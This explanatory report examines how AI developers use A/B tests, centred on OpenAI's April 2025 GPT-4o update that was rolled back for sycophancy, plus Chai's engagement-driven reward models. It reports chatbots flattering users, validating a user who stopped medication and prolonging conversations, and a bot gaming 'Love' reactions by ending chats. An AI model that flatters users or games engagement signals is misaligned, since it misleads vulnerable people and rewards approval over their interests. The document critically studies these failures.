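# What AI developers' A/B tests and behavior rollbacks show about their value choices

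## How a developer tests a chatbot's behavior on its users

A/B testing compares two versions of a product by giving each to a randomly chosen group of users and seeing how the groups differ. Companies that run AI chatbots change them often, and OpenAI uses A/B tests to help decide whether to release a change to all ChatGPT users. The results can show how a chatbot's manner affects its users. The tests can also indicate what the company values, because it chooses which outcomes to measure and what to do when the results conflict.

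A/B testing is much older than chatbots. An A/B test is a simple randomized controlled trial, the kind medical researchers use to test drugs, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2025) traces the design to a 1925 book by the statistician R. A. Fisher. The school also notes that people who pick up a phone are likely to be in an A/B test and often don't notice.

### Terms

A behavior policy is how a developer has set a chatbot to respond, including how much it agrees, praises, refuses or takes sides. If a user asks whether to quit a job and open a café, the chatbot might list the ways the café could fail under one policy and call the plan brave under another. The developer can set a policy by training the model or by writing a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. If the plan is a bad one, calling it brave is an example of sycophancy,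 a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant.

In an A/B test of these two policies, the developer's software would randomly assign café planners to the critical or the admiring version and compare the two groups' averages. An engagement metric measures use, such as whether the café planner opens the chatbot again the next day. A user rating measures approval, such as a thumbs-up under the reply or a choice between two replies shown side by side. Use and approval can differ, since people may come back every day to something they grumble about. A belief effect is a change that a behavior policy causes in what users think or how sure they are, such as a café planner going from 50 to 80 percent sure of success, and neither return visits nor thumbs-ups measure it.

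In a rollback, a developer replaces a released version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, days after releasing an update that made GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic.

### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the steps an update went through at the time. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each, staff often tested many small training adjustments separately and then combined them into a single candidate model.

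OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

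The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. OpenAI's post does not give the weights or the formula, but a made-up example shows why they matter. Suppose the critical café reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for being liked, while the admiring reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and being liked a weight of 0.2, the critical reply scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.50. If the weights change to 0.3 and 0.7, the admiring reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.62. A change in the weights can therefore lead a chatbot to flatter people even if nobody decided that it should.

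The candidate model then goes through offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared prompts without real users. These cover areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for the model's usefulness. Experts inside the company also spend much time talking with the model to check whether anything feels wrong, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release. In May 2025 these mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user and high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a launch.

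Only after the safety checks does OpenAI run an A/B test, on what it describes as a small number of users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, at choices between two responses side by side, and at usage patterns, all in aggregate. If the company is satisfied, the update goes to everyone. (The same post promised changes to this procedure, so it describes OpenAI's practice up to that point.)

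The A/B test is the first step in this sequence that shows how ordinary users respond to the finished candidate. The earlier checks mostly examine what the model writes. But OpenAI lists only two kinds of user rating and a set of engagement metrics for the A/B test. None of these directly measures what users believe, so even a large effect on users' beliefs could fail to show up directly in the results.

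### What random assignment adds

An A/B test estimates a treatment effect, which is the mean outcome under version B minus the mean outcome under version A:

$$\text{treatment effect} = \bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A$$

The outcome $Y$ can be anything the developer can record for each user. The subtraction is easy, but it would usually give the wrong answer for people who had picked their own chatbots.

Suppose 1,000 people have business plans, and half are confident by temperament and half doubtful. After talking to the critical version (A), the confident ones would put their chance of success at 80 out of 100 and the doubtful ones at 40. The admiring version (B) would raise everyone's estimate by 5 points, so the true treatment effect is 5 points.

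If people choose their own chatbot, 400 of the confident people pick B because they enjoy admiration, and so do 100 of the doubtful ones. The B group averages (400 × 85 + 100 × 45) / 500 = 77. The A group has 100 confident people and 400 doubtful ones, and it averages (100 × 80 + 400 × 40) / 500 = 48. A researcher who compared the two groups would report an effect of 29 points, almost six times the real effect of 5 points. The extra 24 points arise because confident people, who score higher with either chatbot, were more likely to choose B.

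If a coin flip assigns people to groups instead, each group gets about 250 people of each temperament. The averages are then about 65 and 60, a difference of about 5. This works even if the researcher never measures confidence or thinks of it, because random assignment is independent of every other variable. *A/B testing under Interference with Partial Network Information* (2024) points out that this includes unknown variables.

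Chance still leaves some imbalance between the groups. With 1,000 people, each group would typically have about 8 too many or too few confident members, which shifts the result by roughly 1.3 points. With 100,000 people, the typical shift is about 0.13 points. A developer with a huge user base can therefore detect effects too small to show up in an ordinary academic study.

The two versions also have to run at the same time. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes how a University of Montreal team tested a chatbot on users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in the summer of 2017. In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned each new conversation to one of six rules for choosing replies and collected about 200 user scores per rule. It ran all the rules at the same time because the audience changed with the time of day,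 the day of the week and the school holidays. It also discarded scores from returning users, whose earlier conversations might have affected their judgment. A company that compared ratings from the month before an update with ratings from the month after would not control for changes in the audience or for the influence of earlier conversations.

Randomization also supports causal conclusions only about what the experimenter assigned. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that 981 people completed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text chat, a voice with an engaging personality or a voice with a neutral one. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but let them choose how much more to use it. Those who used it more were lonelier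 at the end and socialized less. Heavy use could have made them lonelier, or lonely people could have used ChatGPT more, and the random assignment to text or voice can't show which.

### Who else can run the experiment

Taken literally, the claim that only developers can run such experiments is false. Outsiders do it regularly, and some of their studies are large.

The simplest way for outside researchers to run such a test is through the API, the programming interface that lets other software send prompts to a model. They can build their own chat page, recruit volunteers and write the system prompts themselves. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked for up to four minutes with either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one, and the two differed only in their system prompts. Experiments like this can also last longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel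 more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those who got an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks.

The weakness of this route is that a model may behave differently through an API than in the product people use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and chat products. Their sycophancy test used posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reversed the moral roles, and counted how often the model sided with the poster in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 percentage points worse in the chat product than through the API, and one setting of Gemini 3 Flash did 19 points worse. Adding publicly circulated system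 prompts only reduced the average gap across the benchmarks from 6.5 points to 6.4. The companies don't disclose exactly which model answers in each channel, so part of the gap may come from different models rather than from the product around them.

I would not read this as a refutation of API experiments.

The comparison between the two system prompts is still sound because both groups used the same channel, but it is unclear how far the result applies to the real product. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* partly addresses this by checking that its baseline matched the sycophancy of consumer chatbots.

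A browser extension lets outsiders run a test closer to a developer's own, because volunteers keep using their own accounts while the extension changes what they see. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing this without the platform's cooperation. In the strongest example, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues reordered, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, and found that the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Outsiders were therefore able to measure a tiny effect on an attitude on live platforms. However, the sample was selected, because 17,095 people installed the extension but the final sample includes only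 those who kept it for a week and completed a survey. The extension also didn't change what participants saw in their phone apps.

The same approach can work on chatbots. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants used ChatGPT for seven days with an extension that added a panel about environmental impact beside the chat. In principle, an extension could also add an instruction to each message, or researchers could ask volunteers to paste a randomly chosen text into ChatGPT's custom instructions. Both methods would let participants keep their accounts and history, but wouldn't give outsiders access to a newly trained model before its release.

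Some companies let outsiders randomize ordinary users, as Amazon did with the Montreal team. A firm that offers a chatbot to its own customers or staff can also randomize them. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) describes how Microsoft split all traffic to a support chatbot between an old menu-driven version and a new GPT-based one, then compared how often users asked for a human engineer.

| Design | Who takes part | What they use | What is missing |
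|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own chat page | Recruits who know they are in a study | A model with the researchers' instructions | The rest of the product, and the user's history |
| Accounts from the developer, as in Phang and colleagues | Recruits who know they are in a study | The real app with an assigned personality | The user's earlier history, and independence from the developer |
| Browser extension, as in Stray and colleagues | Volunteers who install it | Their own accounts on a computer | Phone apps, and any retraining of the model |
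| Developer's A/B test | Ordinary users, often unaware | The real product with their history | Any outcome the developer doesn't record |

Only the company that runs a chatbot, or someone it lets in, can run an experiment that randomizes the product's ordinary users without their noticing, operates at scale, lasts for months and keeps users' history intact. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and one percent of them would be nearly a thousand times the sample that Stray and colleagues had. Users' history may also matter. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online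 platforms. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for longer than that.

Developers can also run experiments that OpenAI thinks they should not run. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This is one reason the researchers recruited participants instead of experimenting on ordinary ChatGPT users. But OpenAI's account of its small A/B tests mentions opting in only as an extra phase it planned to add. OpenAI could therefore test a personality change on users without their knowledge when it counts thumbs-up ratings, but need their consent to test the same change when it measures loneliness.

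Even a perfect A/B test misses effects that pass from one user to another. If the admiring chatbot convinces someone planning a café, who then convinces a business partner in the other group, both groups change and the measured difference between them shrinks. According to *The Power of A/B Testing under Interference* (2017), the usual comparison of averages is no longer valid in such cases. A test also misses whatever happens after it ends. Facebook found that sending fewer notifications reduced time spent at first but had increased it after a year, though the experts in Sigerson and colleagues thought such reversals were rare.

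## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that had done well in an A/B test, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI gave its account of what went wrong in two posts within about a week of the release. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a second account, based on a New York Times investigation. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

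### From release to rollback

OpenAI had warning signs before the update. In March 2025, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Late that month, OpenAI released a new version of GPT‑4o that staff called GG. The March 27 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes this version as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and better at coding.

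The next version, which staff called HH, began reaching users on April 24, and the rollout finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the change fairly subtle. Its release note listed better memory, better problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". But by April 26 he had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

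Complaints spread over the weekend. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT began insisting he was a messenger from God. These are users' own reports, so they can't show how common such replies were.

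OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was quick because it required no retraining. Such a fix is limited because the model has already learned the behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in training do.

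On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started the full rollback, while the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room to find the cause. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version back first, and paying users followed on Tuesday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone was using the older version by late Tuesday.

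### The suspected cause

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that Tuesday. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". In a longer, more specific post on May 2, OpenAI said HH combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

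OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings are useful in training because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so a model trained on their ratings can also learn to agree with them.

OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the combination could still go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose training initially favors a critical reply to a bad business plan over an admiring one by 0.40 points. The thumbs signal shifts the balance toward admiration by 0.20, the memory change by 0.15 and the fresher data by 0.10. Training still favors the critical reply after any one or two of these changes, but all three together make it favor the admiring reply by 0.05. Real training effects may not simply add together,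 but engineers who tested only the separate changes could still miss this kind of problem.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither post describes the obvious test, retraining HH without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

OpenAI's staff also offered other explanations. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. A bad system message could have made a sycophantic model worse, but it probably wasn't the whole problem, because OpenAI fully rolled back the update the day after it changed the message.

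The new signal also can't easily explain why GG was sycophantic. OpenAI says it introduced the signal in the April update, but Altman complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which would include GG. OpenAI was already using other feedback from users. Its first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. The April signal therefore seems to have pushed GPT-4o further in a direction OpenAI was already taking.

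### What the A/B test found

OpenAI has said very little about the test's results. In its May post, the company wrote only that the few people who received HH during the test appeared to like it.

The employees said engineers had created many candidate versions of GPT‑4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post doesn't mention daily return as a reason for releasing HH.

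*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, quotes a person who worked on GPT‑4o as saying that training on user feedback had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily active users. This suggests that the approach greatly increased use, but the remark gives no number and concerns the approach in general, so it isn't an estimate of HH's effect.

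An average can rise even when a sizable minority strongly dislikes a change, so test users could like the model on average and many people could still ridicule it a few days later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HH makes 90 percent of users 2 percentage points more likely to return the next day and the other 10 percent 8 points less likely. The average return rate still rises by 1 point (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8). OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A tenth of them would be 50 million people, more than enough to fill social media with complaints.

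The release also made the problem easier to notice. A test user who got an oddly flattering reply had little reason to suspect a new model, but once everyone had HH, people could compare screenshots and see that others were getting similarly flattering replies. The complaints therefore don't show that the A/B test measured approval incorrectly, since HH may have been both popular on average and too flattering.

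Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has never published:

- how many users received HH, how it selected them and which version the comparison group used
- how long the test lasted
- how much HH changed daily return and user ratings, and the margin of error
- how many other candidates were in the test, and how they did
- whether the results differed for groups such as new users, heavy users, teenagers or people asking for personal advice
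- HH's scores on the offline evaluations, and the scores it needed for release
- how many expert testers had doubts, and who approved the launch.

Some of these gaps affect how to read the result. Picking the best of several candidates tends to exaggerate its advantage. If five versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top scorer would look about 1.2 standard errors better than it was, on average. The length of the test matters too, because people might enjoy constant praise for three days but tire of it after three weeks.

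Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 about the approval process, the metrics and the threshold for release. Some answers could still come out through legal action. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and its employees agree that some of the people who tested HH by hand had doubts about it, and that OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. They disagree about how clear the testers' warning was and what the rollback achieved.

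| Question | OpenAI's posts | Employees' account in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What bothered the testers? | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style | It was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language |
| Did they identify sycophancy? | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk for a while | The Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss it |
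| What did users get after the rollback? | An earlier version with "more balanced" behavior | GG, which had also been too sycophantic |

The first two rows don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI's statement covers only hands-on testing, and an internal Slack conversation may not have counted. The company also admits that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT‑4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the Slack channel just before the launch decision, but they don't say when the team created it.

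OpenAI and the employees both had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI looks less careless if the warning was vague, and the employees were recalling the episode months later, when lawsuits and reports of users' mental health crises had made it look far more serious. But three employees described the Slack channel, and a member of Model Behavior described the team's objections, so some staff had probably recognized the problem as sycophancy, even if nobody recorded it as a formal test result.

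The employees' account of the rollback has better support. Altman's public complaint about "the last couple of" updates must include the one before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, and no further, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's description can still be true, since GG may well have been more balanced than HH. The company also says it adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use, so people probably didn't get exactly the product they had used in early April.

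### What the launch implies about OpenAI's priorities

One way to find out what a company values is to look at what it gives up when two goals conflict. Suppose OpenAI judged a new version by adding up its effects on daily return, user ratings and expert judgment, with a weight on each. It would release the version if

$$a \cdot \Delta_{\text{return}} + b \cdot \Delta_{\text{ratings}} + c \cdot \Delta_{\text{experts}} > 0$$

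where each $\Delta$ is the new version's score minus the old version's, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights.

In a hypothetical test, a new version gains 2 points on return and 3 on ratings but loses 10 on expert judgment. If return and ratings each have a weight of 1 and expert judgment has a weight of c, the total is 5 − 10c, which is positive only if c is below 0.5. A company that releases this version must therefore be giving expert judgment less than half the weight of return or ratings.

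This is only an upper limit, since c could be 0.49 or zero. A decision not to release a version would give a lower limit. If the same company had rejected another version that gained the same 5 points but lost 20 on expert judgment, then 5 − 20c must have been negative and c must be above 0.25. A record of many releases and rejections could narrow the range, but outsiders usually see only the releases. Even for HH they can't calculate an actual limit, because OpenAI hasn't published any of the score changes.

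At least once, OpenAI gave users' measured approval more weight than experts' doubts, though how much more is unknown. The April 2025 update may not have been the first launch to rest on user approval. In its release notes for August 12, 2024, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer a new GPT‑4o version, though the company couldn't yet say exactly how its responses differed.

HH's other improvements complicate the inference. If better science, math and memory are worth another 4 points in the example, the total becomes 9 − 10c, and c could be as high as 0.9. A company might then release the model despite taking expert judgment almost as seriously as ratings. But OpenAI said that it launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and didn't say that the gains in science and math had decided the matter.

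A harder problem is that OpenAI may not have known what it was accepting. It had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to guess how likely it was that the experts had found a real problem. Suppose it guessed 20 percent. The expected loss is then 2 points instead of 10, and the company would release the model as long as c was below 2.5. Even a company that cared about expert judgment twice as much as about ratings could therefore have launched HH, because it thought the experts were probably wrong.

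So it matters whose account of the warning is right. If testers said only that the model felt slightly off, OpenAI could reasonably have thought the risk was low. If the Model Behavior team had already described the flattery and opened a channel about it, ignorance is a weaker excuse. The company had other reasons to be alert. Its Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, Altman had received the strange emails in March, and its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

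OpenAI was working on such tests but hadn't made them part of its launch process. Since early 2023, it had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT. This difference is some evidence of its priorities, because a company is more likely to measure what it plans to act on. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI should have an evaluation for every goal in its Model Spec.

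People at OpenAI also disagreed about what to value. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come from consumer technology companies, and he recalls that his focus on usage metrics was controversial when he introduced it. The Model Behavior team objected to HH. Years earlier, staff had argued over whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI friends, use OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

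The launch is therefore better evidence of whose objections could stop a release than of what any particular employee wanted. In April 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch, but the doubts of the people responsible for ChatGPT's tone did not stop this one. A company is responsible for that kind of rule even if many of its staff dislike it.

The quick rollback is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. A company that cared only about approval and daily use would have had little reason to withdraw a model that had just won on both. But OpenAI faced public ridicule by that Sunday, so it might have acted to protect its users, its reputation or both. Data from the days after the release could help separate these motives. OpenAI gave up much more engagement by withdrawing HH if people were still returning to it and rating it highly than if return rates and ratings had already fallen. OpenAI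 says it looked at early usage and feedback that weekend, but it hasn't published what it saw.

OpenAI's choice of GG may be more revealing than the original launch, because by then it knew about the sycophancy. To preserve gains in math, science and coding, it kept a version that its chief executive considered too flattering. The need for a working replacement within a day could explain this at first, but it is a weaker explanation for the following months. Between the rollback and the release of GPT‑5 in August, the release notes list no newly trained GPT‑4o, only a change in May to instructions for generating images.

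It's hard to judge how bad this compromise was, because OpenAI hasn't published a figure for how sycophantic GG remained after the company changed its system prompt. OpenAI reportedly chose GG for its abilities, so the choice shows that the company would tolerate some known flattery to keep a more capable model, but not that it put engagement ahead of its users' welfare.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

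OpenAI's most important promise was to change the rule that had allowed HH to launch. It said it would formally approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block the launch. This would apply even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, offer users a choice of personalities, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase. It would explain known limitations when it announced updates, even small ones.

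OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy, at least for its next major model, GPT‑5, which it released on August 7, 2025. It collected conversations typical of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal to train the model to be less sycophantic. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT‑4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT‑5's standard model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model scored 0.040.

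OpenAI also measured sycophancy in live use, during early A/B tests of the standard model. Compared with the latest GPT‑4o, sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. The HH test had lacked this kind of signal, which OpenAI had about three months after the rollback. OpenAI could technically have made the measurement in April if it had made it a priority.

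OpenAI gave only the relative drop, so sycophantic replies might have fallen from 10 in 100 to about 3, or from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 1,000. The comparison was with the latest GPT‑4o, so it doesn't show how HH would have scored. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score of its own design to train GPT‑5. A model can learn to avoid the flattery a scorer detects while still flattering people in ways it misses, and OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether the live test used a different scorer. The test also measured only what the model wrote, not whether users became less certain of bad ideas.

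Outside research gives some support for the improvement. According to Digital Trends, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report in October 2026, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT‑5.2 was substantially safer than GPT‑4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that the later GPT‑5.6 Sol was less likely to feed possible delusions or encourage an unhealthy reliance on the chatbot.

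OpenAI's later safety reports put more emphasis on mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a test with simulated users in mental distress but has no heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but without a published score, outsiders can't tell whether the gains from GPT-5 lasted. A test of conversations about distress wouldn't necessarily detect sycophancy in other conversations, such as praise for a bad business plan.

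OpenAI has kept its promise about small updates unevenly. In June 2025, its release notes for an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode listed odd changes in pitch and unintended sounds resembling ads as known limitations. But the notes for five updates to its Instant models between January and May 2026 describe only improvements, such as a more conversational or more measured tone. OpenAI does now publish safety documents for some updates that might once have received only a short note. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for the October 2026 updates to its GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna models.

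Users did get a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", but the release notes through August 2026 don't mention an opt-in alpha phase. It is unclear how far OpenAI moved away from short-term feedback. In December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which Schechner and colleagues say included the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT‑4o sycophantic. They report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. OpenAI may be right that it can use the ratings more safely now, since it can also train against sycophancy, but that safeguard works only if OpenAI's sycophancy score detects the flattery that users reward.

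The promise that expert testers can now stop a launch is the hardest to check. Release notes list what OpenAI released, so a model that testers blocked wouldn't normally appear there. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4‑mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. This shows a willingness to reverse a release, but not that testers can stop one, since the warning came from monitoring after the launch.

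A small update in March 2026 addressed a problem closer to the original one. Less than two weeks after introducing GPT‑5.3 Instant, OpenAI changed it to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in its replies. Such phrases invite the user to send another message, and HH had also been too eager to keep conversations going. Either the reviewers missed the habit before the launch, or they noticed it and didn't consider it serious enough to block the model.

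## Why the tests measure use and approval rather than belief

HH won its A/B test on return visits and user preference, but OpenAI has published no numbers from that test. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has disclosed more. In 2023 it described a series of its A/B tests in enough detail to follow one test from the training data to the share of users still active a month later.

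### One published test, step by step

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make a social chatbot as engaging as possible. They used a version of GPT‑J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. The model is long out of date, but the simple method shows how a developer can turn users' behavior into training data.

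The researchers first needed examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of them would have been slow and expensive, so they took labels from what users did. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and not if the conversation soon ended. In a conversation with ten replies, one version of this rule labels the first eight good and the last two bad. A second rule counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to get a different one. These labels are crude. If someone stops chatting because their bus has arrived, the first rule still labels the last replies bad. But accidents like this mostly add noise, and Chai had 50 million partial conversations to learn from.

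Next, the researchers trained a smaller model, called a reward model, to predict the labels. Without changing the chatbot, they had it write four possible replies to each user message and showed the user only the one that the reward model scored highest.

Chai then tested this setup on its users. Most tests ran for about twelve hours and compared the average number of messages that users sent per session. If a reward model beat the previous best, Chai ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and recorded who was still using the app up to 30 days later. One 30-day test compared three reward models with a group that had none:

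| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention, the share of users who stay, the least. The one that avoided requests for a different reply barely lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was twice as large. The paper includes margins of about 4.5 points for the retention figures but no explanation of how they were calculated. The gap between the two gains, 12.1 and 24.7, is about twice the combined margin, so it probably isn't due to chance. A company that wants "engagement" therefore still has to choose between longer conversations and higher retention.

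The paper's abstract is less reliable than this table. According to the abstract, the approach lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent, which "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30 percent. The largest increase in length in the results is about 54 percent, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a differently trained chatbot in the same test. The reward model that raised retention by 30 percent lengthened conversations by only 17 percent. The paper also still has "X%" in place of some results.

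The retention gain is also relative. If 10 of every 100 new users in the comparison group were active on day 30, about 13 of every 100 would be active with the best reward model. The paper doesn't give the actual share.

Chai asked users only for a rating of one to four stars on 5 percent of replies. It didn't ask whether the conversations had changed their minds about anything or left them feeling better or worse.

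### Later tests by developers

Chai used the same kind of test a year later. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave some users a chatbot that picked one of three small models at random for each reply, and gave others OpenAI's much larger GPT‑3.5. Over 30 days, the mixture did better on retention and engagement. They concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", so they also tracked the average time each visitor spent on the app, which is another measure of use.

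*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test that measured approval, using a chatbot whose users could leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The developers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it to train two new versions of the chatbot, one moderately and one aggressively. They then randomly assigned users to the old version or one of the new ones, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The aggressive version received the most Love reactions and the old version the fewest. The researchers read the replies and found that the most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The aggressive version had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people tend to leave a Love reaction on a warm goodbye.

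Because of that side effect, the measures of approval and use conflicted. A developer tracking only Love reactions would have preferred the aggressive version, while one tracking conversation length might have rejected it.

A more recent paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), shows how routine these tests have become. The developers ran an A/B test for every model update and every promising change in training. They judged success mainly by engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which people use the chatbot. If ten people use it for a combined 28 days out of a possible 70, breadth is 40 percent. Depth is the average amount of use among people who use it at all.

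Depth alone can mislead a developer. Suppose 50 people in the control group send 20 messages each. In the test group, 50 similar people do the same, and the new version attracts another 10 who send 2 messages each. Depth falls from 20 to 17 although nobody has used the chatbot less. Breadth would show the gain. *CharacterFlywheel* also tracked how often the model refused normal requests or ignored instructions, but it judged whether an update was a success by use.

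### Why use is the easy thing to measure

A chatbot company's servers handle every message anyway, so the company can count return visits and messages for all its users at almost no extra cost. It also has no missing data, because a user who never comes back counts as zero return visits, which is useful information. To learn what someone believes, the company usually has to ask, and most people ignore surveys.

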